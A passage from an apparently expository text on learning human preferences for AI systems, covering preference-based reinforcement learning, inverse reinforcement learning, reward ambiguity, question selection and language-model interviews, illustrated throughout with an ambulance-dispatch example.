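3. Fit a utility or reward function to all the answers so far.
4. Adjust the policy so that it scores better on the fitted function, and return to the first step.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag gave the approach its name in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). According to *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), their method grouped similar states into clusters and described each trajectory by the share of its states in each cluster. A trajectory's utility was a weighted sum of these shares. To choose the weights, the method penalised any comparison in which the preferred trajectory's utility was not at least 1 higher than the other's. The penalty was proportional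 to the shortfall. The person compared each new trajectory with the best ones so far.

Christiano and colleagues scaled the loop to much larger problems. They replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, and fitted it to people's answers using the Bradley–Terry formula. They also showed people clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories, and a typical answer took 3 to 5 seconds. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as later work by Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

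"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, each with a true reward function that was hidden from the learner and used only to measure the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The games were harder, and after 5,500 human comparisons the learner matched or beat training on the true reward in some games but could not finish the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The results with human comparisons come from a single run per task, so they are less certain than the results with computer-generated comparisons, which average several runs.

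The method also trained one of the simulated robots to do repeated backflips, a goal for which nobody had written a reward function. This took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The early comparisons came from clumsy play, so the reward function fitted to them was unreliable for the more skilful play that training produced. Collecting comparisons throughout training corrects such faults because the person sees what the current policy does.

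### Policies, trajectories and steps

The most direct approach to the third step of the loop is to learn a policy without learning utilities. Some methods run two policies, ask which produced the better trajectory, and keep the policies that win most often. Wirth and colleagues point out that these methods need many comparisons, because answers about one pair of policies cannot be reused for another pair.

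*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a way to reuse them. Let π(τ) be the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in trajectory τ. The method sets the probability that the person prefers τ to τ′ at

π(τ)^α / [π(τ)^α + π(τ′)^α]

where α is a positive number. If the products are .2 and .1, this probability is 2/3 when α = 1 and 4/5 when α = 2. The formula is Bradley–Terry with α ln π(τ) in place of utility, so fitting it makes the policy more likely to take the actions in preferred trajectories. However, a product of many probabilities tends to be small, so the formula is biased against long trajectories unless the person compares trajectories of equal length.

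Akrour's group instead learned a utility for whole trajectories in 2011. Such a utility can reflect anything included in the description of a trajectory. If the dispatcher objects to giving one crew three long drives in a shift, the designer can add a feature that counts such cases. However, the utility does not identify which steps made a trajectory good, which makes the policy harder to improve.

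Christiano and colleagues instead learned a reward function, which gives each step a number and adds up the numbers. Standard algorithms can then use it to improve the policy, and the designer may be able to reuse it in a new environment. But such a sum can represent the dispatcher's objection to a third long drive only if the state records how many long drives each crew has made. Wirth and colleagues warn that the method is prone to error when the person judging knows more about the situation than the state contains.

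### Gaussian processes

All of these methods have to generalise from the trajectories a person has compared to the many they have not. A single best-fitting utility function estimates a utility for every trajectory, including those unlike any in the record. A Gaussian process also indicates how uncertain each estimate is. It is a probability distribution over utility functions, in which the utilities of any finite set of trajectories have a joint normal distribution. The designer specifies how strongly the utilities of different trajectories are correlated, usually by giving similar trajectories a high correlation. Each comparison then updates the distribution.

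Suppose the options are standby points A, B and C, which are far apart, and A′, which is close to A. Before any comparisons, each utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The utilities of A and A′ have a correlation of .9, and the other utilities are uncorrelated. The noise in a comparison is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The dispatcher picks A over B once. We can then calculate how much better than B each of the other points is likely to be:

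| Compared with B | Estimated gap | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .92 | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| A′ | .88 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| C | .46 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Almost all of the evidence about A carries over to A′. The estimate for C is also above zero, because B has lost a comparison, but it is almost as uncertain as before. A designer can use these figures to avoid a policy whose high score rests on little evidence, or to decide which pair to ask about next.

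Benavoli and Azzimonti credit Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani with introducing these models for preferences in 2005. One of the advantages they list is that the designer need not assume a particular formula for the utility. The main disadvantage is computing time, which in the basic version grows with the cube of the amount of data, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. Some approximations scale much better. The stated uncertainty also depends on the correlations the designer chose. If a river separates A from A′, the two points may be very different for the dispatcher, and the model will be wrong about A′ even though its stated uncertainty there is almost as low as at A.

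### Learning from demonstrations

Sometimes the designer has no comparisons, only a record of an experienced dispatcher at work. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward function that explains such behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the basic condition in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. The observed policy is optimal for a reward function r exactly when, for every action x,

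(P_π − P_x)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

Here r lists the reward for each state, I is the identity matrix, P_π is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_x is the same matrix if the agent takes action x. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there by following the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, no other action leads to states with a higher value on average.

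Suppose an idle ambulance is at either the north or the south base, and at each step the dispatcher can leave it there or move it to the other. The dispatcher always chooses the north base. Under this policy, the ambulance will be in the north from the next step onwards wherever it starts, so the value of being in the north minus the value of being in the south is r(north) − r(south). The condition therefore reduces to r(north) ≥ r(south).

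A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition whatever the agent does, because every state then has a value of zero and no action can lead to anything better. Total indifference poses the same difficulty, since it weakly rationalises any set of choices. Early methods addressed this by selecting the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the greatest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives 1 for the north and −1 for the south. That is the strongest preference the limits allow, although the dispatcher would behave the same way if the north were only slightly better.

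Most later work uses an error model instead. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to all possible trajectories. In a random environment, the formula also has to account for chance events. Under this model, a reward of zero everywhere implies that the dispatcher acts at random, so nearly always waiting in the north is strong evidence against that reward.

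Many reward functions can fit the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analyse this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons of trajectories, and find that it often remains even with infinite data. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best or which of two trajectories is better. Adding the same number to the reward at every step does not change comparisons between trajectories of equal length.

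Reward can also be moved from one step to another without changing the total. If we give each state a number Φ and add Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, the additions over a whole trajectory sum to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). For example, suppose an ambulance drives from its base to a bridge and then to a patient, and Φ is 0 at the base, 5 at the bridge and 0 at the patient's house. The first leg gains 5 and the second loses 5. If all trajectories start at the base and end at a patient's house, comparing whole trajectories cannot reveal the change. A designer looking at the fitted rewards might conclude that the dispatcher cares about reaching the bridge.

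Comparisons of short clips can detect such changes, since a clip may end at the bridge. But this assumes people judge a clip only by what happens in it, and they may also consider where it is leading. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found people tended to favour any progress towards passing another car. Their choices in effect moved reward to earlier steps, and the learner did better than one trained by the standard method on the true reward.

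Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the designer will use the reward function. To choose a base under the same conditions, the designer only needs to know that the north is at least as good as the south. But if moving the ambulance now uses expensive fuel, the designer needs to know how much better the north is to decide whether the ambulance should still go there, and the demonstrations give no information about that.

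### Separating aims from errors

If an agent acts optimally, we can reduce the ambiguity by observing it in many environments. The dispatcher's response to rising fuel prices, for example, would show roughly how much the north is worth. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of observation is enough if we do not know how rational the agent is.

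We can describe a person as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair explains a policy π if p(R) = π. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, because every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

This may seem like a technicality, because we would normally reject such a planner as contrived and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity does not help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and point to three very simple explanations of anything the dispatcher does:

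- The dispatcher wants nothing, and would act this way whatever the reward.
- The dispatcher gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The dispatcher gets −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program that outputs a correct explanation of the dispatcher's policy already contains enough information to calculate the policy. A few more lines of code will convert the policy into any of these three explanations, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest correct explanation. If we could find the true explanation, we could reverse the sign of its reward and make its planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This would give the same behaviour and add almost no complexity. A fairly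 competent dispatcher who wants patients to live is therefore about as simple an explanation as one who wants them to die and is equally bad at achieving it.

The practical consequences could be severe. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that if any reward function is possible, every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret. Some policy has the largest possible regret, M, under some reward function. Any other policy falls short of the best by some amount x under that reward function, so it beats the worst policy by M − x. If the sign of the reward is reversed, the worst policy instead beats it by M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2, so the policy's regret is at least M/2 under one of the two reward functions.

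One reply is that people routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable aim or a mistake. Their argument does not settle how strong the assumptions have to be. The Bradley–Terry model already contains one, since it requires β to be positive, so that people pick the better option more often than not. Without this requirement, we could change the sign of both β and every utility and get the same probabilities. This modest assumption rules out the murderous dispatcher, but it does not help with the dispatcher who is wrong about the probabilities.

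Other replies try to model the errors. Owain Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This works only for biases that someone has thought to include. A more flexible method starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adjusts it to fit people's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try. They are more doubtful about treating every apparent mistake as the best use of limited brainpower, which they consider extremely difficult in practice. They also doubt that we can simply ask people which of their actions were mistakes, because the answers change with details such as the order of the questions.

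The argument is weaker in claiming that a preference for simplicity will select the bad explanations, since the true explanation might be just as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true one is probably much more complex, because it has to specify the size of every bias, but they present this as a conjecture. Their measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one. None of this affects the reversed explanation, which is close to the true one in complexity whether or not the conjecture holds.

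### Combining comparisons and demonstrations

Designers often have some demonstrations and can also ask for comparisons. The usual practice is to learn from the demonstrations first and then adjust the result using comparisons, but the second stage can lose information from the demonstrations. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) proposes LEOPARD, a method that uses demonstrations and comparisons together throughout.

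LEOPARD converts every kind of feedback into partial rankings of trajectories. A comparison ranks one trajectory above another. A good demonstration ranks above everything the learner has done so far, and a bad demonstration, which shows what to avoid, ranks below it. The person may also rank the demonstrations among themselves. For each trajectory τ that ranks above some others, the method treats the ranking as a noisy choice of τ from a menu containing τ and everything below it:

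P = exp βR(τ) / [exp βR(τ) + Σ exp βR(τ′)], summing over all τ′ ranked below τ

R is the total reward of a trajectory. When only one trajectory ranks below τ, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. When β = 1, a demonstration whose reward is 1 higher than that of each of two learner trajectories has a 58% probability of ranking above both. Brown and colleagues fit the reward function by minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, plus a penalty for rewards that change abruptly from one step to the next. They prove that if this total falls below ln 2, the fitted rewards agree with every ranking in the feedback.

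They tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks: making a robot run (Half Cheetah and Ant), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and crossing a grid without falling off a cliff (Cliff Walking). They compared it with two alternatives. The first was the usual two-stage practice, using a neural-network version of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (DeepIRL) and then the method of Christiano and colleagues. The second, Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP), also combines both kinds of feedback. The table shows the average true reward at the end of training when the feedback was half comparisons and half good demonstrations. For the two alternatives, it gives the best result from several settings.

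| Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| DeepIRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |

Each figure averages 16 runs, except on Cliff Walking, where Brown and colleagues removed some extremely bad runs, including two of LEOPARD's. The differences are large compared with the variation between runs. Part of LEOPARD's advantage comes from the rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use. With only good demonstrations, LEOPARD still came first on three tasks, but DeepIRL scored higher on Cliff Walking (849 against 580).

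Combining kinds of feedback helped on some tasks but not others. Comparisons and good demonstrations together gave the best result on Half Cheetah, but good demonstrations alone were best on Lunar Lander and Ant. When bad demonstrations replaced some of the good ones, the score rose from 580 to 883 on Cliff Walking but fell from 3,000 to 754 on Ant.

No people took part in these tests. Brown and colleagues trained agents on the true reward to produce the demonstrations, and generated the comparisons by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the true reward. The simulated person's errors were therefore exactly the kind that LEOPARD assumes. A human dispatcher with a false belief about the bridge would make different errors, and the experiments don't show how well the method would handle them. The rule that good demonstrations rank above everything the learner does could also cause trouble with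 real people, because it becomes false once the learner outperforms the demonstrator.

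## Choosing which questions to ask

So far the designer has mostly worked with whatever choices the dispatcher made. A designer who can ask further questions has to decide which ones are worth the dispatcher's time. The designer already knows whether it is better to reach both districts or neither, so asking that would be pointless. It would help to ask whether to wait north or south, because the two answers lead to different conclusions about u(b) and u(c), the utilities of reaching only the north and only the south.

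Each possible answer leaves a set of utility functions that fit it. The designer can therefore evaluate a question before asking it, by working out what these sets are, how likely each one is, and how useful it would be to know that the dispatcher's utility function lies in it. (We assume for now that the dispatcher answers truthfully, although people sometimes have reasons not to.)

### The value of an experiment

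*Modeling the Modeler* (Payró and Piermont, 2024) develops this idea into a general theory. In its model, an experiment consists of a menu of options and a partition of that menu into groups. The person picks an option, and the designer sees only which group it belongs to. If each option has its own group, the designer sees the exact pick. When groups are larger, the designer sees less. For example, if the options are policies, the designer may see where the ambulance went on one shift but not what the dispatcher would have done in a flood.

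The designer starts with a probability distribution μ over the utility functions the person might have. For each group, let W be the set of utility functions that would lead the person to pick something from that group. Then μ(W) is the probability that the person picks from the group, which would tell the designer that the person's utility function is in W. This assumes that people choose without error and that ties have probability zero.

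Payró and Piermont argue that any rational choice of experiments should obey three principles:

1. Information monotonicity: seeing the pick in more detail is never worse.
2. Structural invariance: two experiments that can identify the same sets of utility functions are equally valuable.
3. Identification separability: the value of what the designer learns does not depend on what the designer would have learned if the person had chosen differently.

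The third principle is the least obvious. Suppose a menu has four standby points, two in each of two districts, and consider two experiments. In the first, a coin toss decides whether the designer sees the exact pick or learns only its district. In the second, the coin toss decides which district's picks the designer sees exactly, and if the pick is in the other district, the designer learns only that. Both experiments give the designer an even chance of seeing the exact pick, whatever the dispatcher picks. The principle therefore requires the designer to value them equally.

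The main theorem concerns a designer who may choose between experiments at random and who evaluates such lotteries by expected utility. This designer obeys the three principles if and only if they rank experiments by expected identification value:

F = Σ q(e) Σ μ(W) τ(W)

The first sum is over the experiments e that the designer might run, and q(e) is the probability of running e. The second is over the sets W that e can identify. The last term, τ(W), is the value to the designer of learning that the person's utility function is in W. Learning nothing has a value of 0, and dividing a set into smaller ones must never reduce the average value. Otherwise τ can be any function, so it can reflect whatever the designer wants the information for.

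Suppose the designer can ask one question before choosing a standby rule, and considers all pairs of values for u(b) and u(c) between 0 and 1 equally likely. Waiting north and waiting south then each have a .488 probability of being the best rule, and waiting between has a probability of .024. Without asking anything, the designer has a .488 chance of choosing the best rule. We can let τ(W) be the increase in that chance from learning that the utilities are in W.

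| Question | Dispatcher's pick | μ(W) | Designer's best guess | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North or south? | north | .500 | north | .976 |
| | south | .500 | south | .976 |
| North or between? | north | .536 | north | .911 |
| | between | .464 | south | .949 |

The average chance of being right is .976 after the first question and .929 after the second, so their expected identification values are about .49 and .44. These values depend on the designer's purpose. If the designer only wants to know whether u(b) is above .8, τ is 1 for a set that settles this and 0 for any other set. Both questions then have a value of 0, because neither can settle it.

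### Two experiments that identify the same preferences

Structural invariance can apply to experiments that look different. Payró and Piermont give an example with three prizes, which we can take to be an early, midway or late meal break. The person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the person chooses once from each of two menus.

- In experiment A, the first menu contains an early break for certain and three gambles, each giving an even chance of two of the three times. The second menu offers a 60% chance of midway and 40% of late, or the reverse.
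- In experiment B, the first menu contains each of the three times for certain. The second contains a gamble giving early with probability 2/3 and midway with 1/3, another giving early with 2/3 and late with 1/3, and a third giving all three times equal chances.

In experiment A, the first menu shows where early ranks. If early is the best time, the person picks the guaranteed early option. If early is the worst, they pick the gamble between midway and late. If early is in the middle, they pick the gamble between early and the best time. The second menu shows whether midway is better than late.

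In experiment B, the person's choice from the first menu shows which time they like best, and their choice from the second shows which they like least. Each gamble on the second menu gives early a 1/3 chance and splits the remaining 2/3 equally between two of the three times, which can include early. The person therefore picks the gamble that leaves the worst time out of the split.

Either experiment therefore reveals only which of the six possible strict rankings the person has, not how much better one time is than another. Structural invariance requires the designer to value the two experiments equally, however the information will be used.

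This conclusion depends on the assumption that people choose without error. Suppose the person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and their utilities for midway and late differ by 1. If asked directly, they would pick the better of the two 73% of the time. The two gambles on experiment A's second menu differ in expected utility by only .2, so the person would pick the better one 55% of the time. Two experiments that are equivalent when people choose without error can therefore differ greatly in how much they reveal about real people.

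### Measuring information by entropy

A designer with no particular use in mind may simply want to reduce uncertainty. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Suppose n utility functions are equally likely, which gives an entropy of log₂ n. An answer that identifies the set W leaves n·μ(W) of them, still equally likely, so the entropy falls to log₂ n + log₂ μ(W). The reduction is −log₂ μ(W). If we use this as τ(W), the value of a single experiment becomes

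F = −Σ μ(W) log₂ μ(W)

This is the entropy of the answer itself. If people never err, a question is informative to exactly the extent that the designer can't predict the answer. (When the utility functions are not equally likely, the reduction after a particular answer may differ from −log₂ μ(W), but the average reduction is still F.)

A question with two equally likely answers provides 1 bit of information, while one whose answers have probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 provides .81 bits. "North or south?" is clearly a better question than "north or between?" for choosing a standby rule, but they provide almost the same amount of information, 1 bit and .996 bits respectively.

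Payró and Piermont do not think rationality requires the entropy measure. They say it builds in a particular attitude to risk, because an evenly split question always rules out half the possibilities, while the amount an uneven one rules out depends on the answer. But in their example the evenly split question also rules out more on average, so risk is not the only difference. A question split 3/4 to 1/4 rules out a quarter of the possibilities with probability 3/4 and three quarters with probability 1/4, which averages 3/8. A better reason to reject the entropy measure is that some things may be much more important for the designer to know than others.

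### Asking one question at a time

A designer who sees each answer before choosing the next question can learn much faster. Suppose the designer wants to know u(b). The dispatcher chooses between b for certain and a gamble that gives a with probability p and d otherwise. The first question uses p = .5. If the dispatcher picks b, then u(b) is above .5, and the next question uses p = .75. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024. Ten evenly spaced values of p, fixed in advance, would narrow it to 1/11.

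When several utilities are unknown, the best sequence of questions is usually too hard to compute. Designers therefore tend to be greedy, choosing the best next question each time without planning further ahead. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a guarantee for greedily choosing questions by the information they are expected to provide. If the questions come from a finite set, a greedy sequence three times as long as the best sequence yields at least 95% as much information. Designers can instead choose each question to reduce maximum regret, the most that a policy could fall short of the best one.

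Halving works badly if people make mistakes. Suppose u(b) is .7 but the dispatcher wrongly picks the gamble when p = .5. Every later question will then use a p below .5, and the estimate will approach .5 even if all the other answers are correct. A designer who expects errors should use an error model such as Bradley–Terry, so that no single answer rules anything out.

### Questions that are too close to call

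Even with an error model, the designer can ask questions that people can't answer reliably. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. Every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the ideal one. The robot could ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly discerning person's answer would rule out half the range, but a real person would barely notice the difference.

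This problem affects a popular method called volume removal, which picks the question with the highest value of

1 − Σ P(answer)²

where P(answer) is the learner's probability for each answer. With two options, this is highest when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same option twice always achieves the maximum, although the answer reveals nothing. They suggest that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at some other, more useful one.

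They propose choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | utility)

H stands for entropy. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's utility function. This remaining uncertainty depends on how hard the person finds the question. A good question is therefore one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can give confidently.

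For example, suppose the person's utility falls by 1 for each metre per second away from their ideal speed, and they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner could ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, or between 2 and 8. Both questions divide the range at 5, so H(answer) is 1 bit for each. But the person would pick the better of 4.9 and 5.1 at most 55% of the time, so the information gain is only about .007 bits. For 2 and 8 it is about .76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

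Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated tasks, and information gain learned faster in all of them. They also tested both methods with 15 people in two of the simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method for each task, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. The samples are small. Each person also had to rank the relevant features beforehand, which probably made their answers more consistent than a typical user's.

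Information gain is only as good as the error model. If the designer thinks the person is more discerning than they are, the method will again favour pairs that are too close. Another option is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, so that the probability of picking x over y becomes

1 / (1 + exp[δ + u(y) − u(x)])

The rest of the probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1 and no difference in utility, a person picks each option 27% of the time and answers "about equal" 46% of the time.

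However, "about equal" may also attract people who find the options incomparable. Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023), in *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, let people label two trajectories equally good or incomparable, then discard the incomparable pairs. This avoids recording a false tie but loses the person's judgement that the two can't be compared.

The designer also has to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its information gain. They prove that the learner should stop as soon as every question's gain is less than its penalty, since later questions can only become less informative. To use this rule, the designer has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the dispatcher's time is worth.

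### Comparing policies with several objectives

The designer's aim is usually to find a good policy, and for that an approximate utility function may be enough. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, present an algorithm for the case where a policy has k objectives, such as speed, comfort and safety. Each policy has an expected score on every objective, and its value to a particular person is a weighted sum of those scores. The algorithm has to find the best policy for someone whose weights are unknown, using only their comparisons of policies:

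1. For each objective, compute the policy that scores highest on it. Ask the person to compare these policies, and use the winner as a benchmark.
2. Without asking the person anything, find further policies whose scores are as different as possible from the benchmark's and from each other's.
3. For each of these policies, find the probability α at which the person can't distinguish it from a lottery that runs the benchmark with probability α and does nothing otherwise. This takes a series of comparisons that repeatedly halve the range of α. If the policy is better than the benchmark, swap their roles.
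4. Each α gives the ratio between two policies' values. Solve the resulting equations for the weights, then compute the best policy.

To apply this to the ambulance, we can treat the probabilities of endings a, b and c as three objectives with weights 1, u(b) and u(c). Keeping the ambulance in the garage counts as doing nothing, because it always leads to d, which has a utility of 0. Suppose u(b) = .9 and u(c) = .5. Waiting north is worth .75, waiting between about .63 and waiting south .55, so waiting north becomes the benchmark. The dispatcher's α is .733 for waiting south and .837 for waiting between, so

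.30 + .50·u(c) = .733 × [.30 + .50·u(b)]

.32 + .22·u(b) + .22·u(c) = .837 × [.30 + .50·u(b)]

Solving these gives approximately the right utilities. But if the second α were .847, the estimates would be about .72 and .37. The equations are this sensitive because waiting between has nearly the same probabilities as choosing north or south by a coin toss. This is why the second step looks for policies that are as different as possible. The error does no harm here, since waiting north is still the best rule under the wrong estimates.

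Shao and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to k log(k/ε), where ε is the smallest difference in value that the person can detect. In one version of the algorithm, the final policy falls short of the best by at most a constant times k^(13/6) ε^(1/3). This guarantee is weak because the person would have to detect differences a thousand times smaller to reduce the bound tenfold. Whether a better dependence on ε is possible remains open.

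The algorithm also relies on strong assumptions. The designer must know how the environment behaves, and some policy must score zero on every objective. The person's values must be a weighted sum of the objectives, and they must answer correctly whenever two policies differ by more than ε. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the person can answer wrongly no matter how much the policies differ, and one wrong answer can mislead the search for α as it misled the search for u(b).

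People also need to understand the policies they are comparing, and few could judge a list of instructions for every possible situation. Shao and colleagues therefore summarise each policy as at most k + 1 trajectories with their probabilities. For example, a summary might show a route to the airport that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise. The summary has the same average scores as the policy but may not show how widely they vary, so somebody who cares about that variation might rank two summaries differently from the policies they represent.

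### Interviews by language models

A designer can leave the questions to a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), which interviews the person. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is ethical to steal bread, or what counts as a valid email address. The model then predicted their answers to further questions on the same subject. Among the study's 388 participants, including those in comparison groups, the interviews often led to better predictions than descriptions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled.

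A longer interview about a person's life does not seem to help much in predicting their specific decisions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten main questions about their lives and values, followed by three to five questions based on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, most with three or four options. Another model, GPT-5, predicted their answers from different parts of the interview.

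| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | .392 |
| The ten main answers | .395 |
| The whole interview | .400 |
| The interviewer's summary | .388 |
| The other participants' most common answer, without a model | .407 |

None of the differences is statistically reliable. The sample is small, but the interviews probably did not improve accuracy by more than about three percentage points. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did about as well as fixed ones. Among the 26 people who answered both kinds, accuracy was .402 with the tailored questions and .394 with the fixed ones.

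Su and colleagues investigated whether the predictor had missed something in the interviews. They used a newer model from a different company to examine 453 wrong predictions, and in 85% of them it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. When the model was given the interviews without the answers or predictions, it found relevant evidence in about half the cases. The option favoured by that evidence was the person's choice in only 35% of those cases, whereas the most common answer was right in 48%. No human checked these judgements, though a second model gave similar results.

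Measured by expected identification value, the interviews mostly identified the wrong sets. Learning that someone values loyalty, for example, rules out few of the utility functions that disagree about a particular dilemma. The interviews did reveal something about personality, since the follow-up questions raised the model's success at guessing people's self-reported personality type within two guesses from 33% to 54%.

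*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found no advantage from adaptive questions. The study randomly assigned 139 homeowners to an interview led by a language model and 154 to fixed questions with no follow-ups. A model then used each person's interview to predict their responses to six advertisements and other marketing materials. Both kinds of interview gave better predictions than demographic information alone, but the adaptive interviews did no better than the fixed questions, even though they drew longer and broader answers.

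Neither study chose its questions by calculating what the answers would reveal about the decisions to be predicted, so adaptive questions could still help. Su and colleagues recommend asking about past decisions that involved the same kinds of trade-off. Their fixed questions, including one about a forced compromise, partly did this but did not improve accuracy. Deng and colleagues tried a closer match, also giving the model a participant's response to one similar task, and its predictions of that person's ratings improved.

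## Preferences about behaviour that never occurs

Suppose the designer adopts "wait north" for the ambulance. Ending c, in which the ambulance reaches only the southern patient, then never occurs, and the rule's score, .30 + .50·u(b), does not contain u(c). But the designer rejected "wait south", which scores .30 + .50·u(c), because u(b) seemed higher than u(c). The case for keeping the rule therefore depends on how bad c is, however long the rule is in use. Comparing policies requires a value for every outcome that any of them might produce, including those that the winning policy rules out.

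Threats raise the same problem. Suppose a garage repairs the ambulances and returns one in five late, and the dispatcher loses 5 units of utility each time. The dispatcher threatens to take the work elsewhere if the garage is late again, which would lose the dispatcher a further 40. If the threat always works, it saves an average of 1 unit per repair and the dispatcher never loses the 40. But if the garage is still late with probability ε, the expected loss is 45ε, so the threat is worth making only if ε is below 1/45, or about 2%. The garage also has to believe the threat, and it may not if it thinks the dispatcher would rather accept another late return than lose the 40. So to judge the threat, we need a value for carrying it out, which never happens if the threat works.

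Behaviour can be missing from the record for three reasons. A situation may never have arisen, such as a flood that closes the only bridge. An option may be possible but never have been offered, such as a standby rule that nobody has tried. Or the option may be impossible, such as saving a patient on a night when nobody is ill.

### Situations that never arise

The off-path part of a policy, in game theorists' terms, is the part that covers situations that are never reached. Payró and Piermont use a small game to show how much can go unobserved in this part. We can adapt their game to a scheme in which ambulance services lend each other crews. The dispatcher first decides whether to join. If the dispatcher joins, chance determines whether a neighbour asks for a crew by day or by night, and the dispatcher then lends one or refuses. A policy must specify whether to join, whether to lend by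 day and whether to lend by night, so there are eight policies.

If any request would come by day, an observer can distinguish only three groups of policies: the four that stay out, the two that join and lend by day, and the two that join and refuse by day. If all eight policies were equally likely beforehand, the observer gets, on average, 1.5 of the 3 bits needed to identify the policy. A dispatcher who stays out reveals nothing about lending, even if they stayed out because they dreaded a request at night.

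The obvious remedy is to ask people in advance what they would do in each situation. Economists call this the strategy method, and Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, trace it to work by Reinhard Selten in 1967. Selten's participants first played a game live to become familiar with it. They then wrote complete strategies, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most experiments now use a simpler version, in which people state their choice for each situation and the choice for the situation that arises takes effect. The alternative, direct response, is to observe what people do when a situation arises.

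The strategy method can yield far more data than direct response. In one experiment by Charness and Matthew Rabin, a first player could take 550 points for each player or pass the decision to a second player. The second player could then give the first player 750 and keep 375, or give each player 400. Only 5 of the 66 first players passed. The strategy method still produced 66 observations of the second player's choice, instead of the 5 that direct response would have produced.

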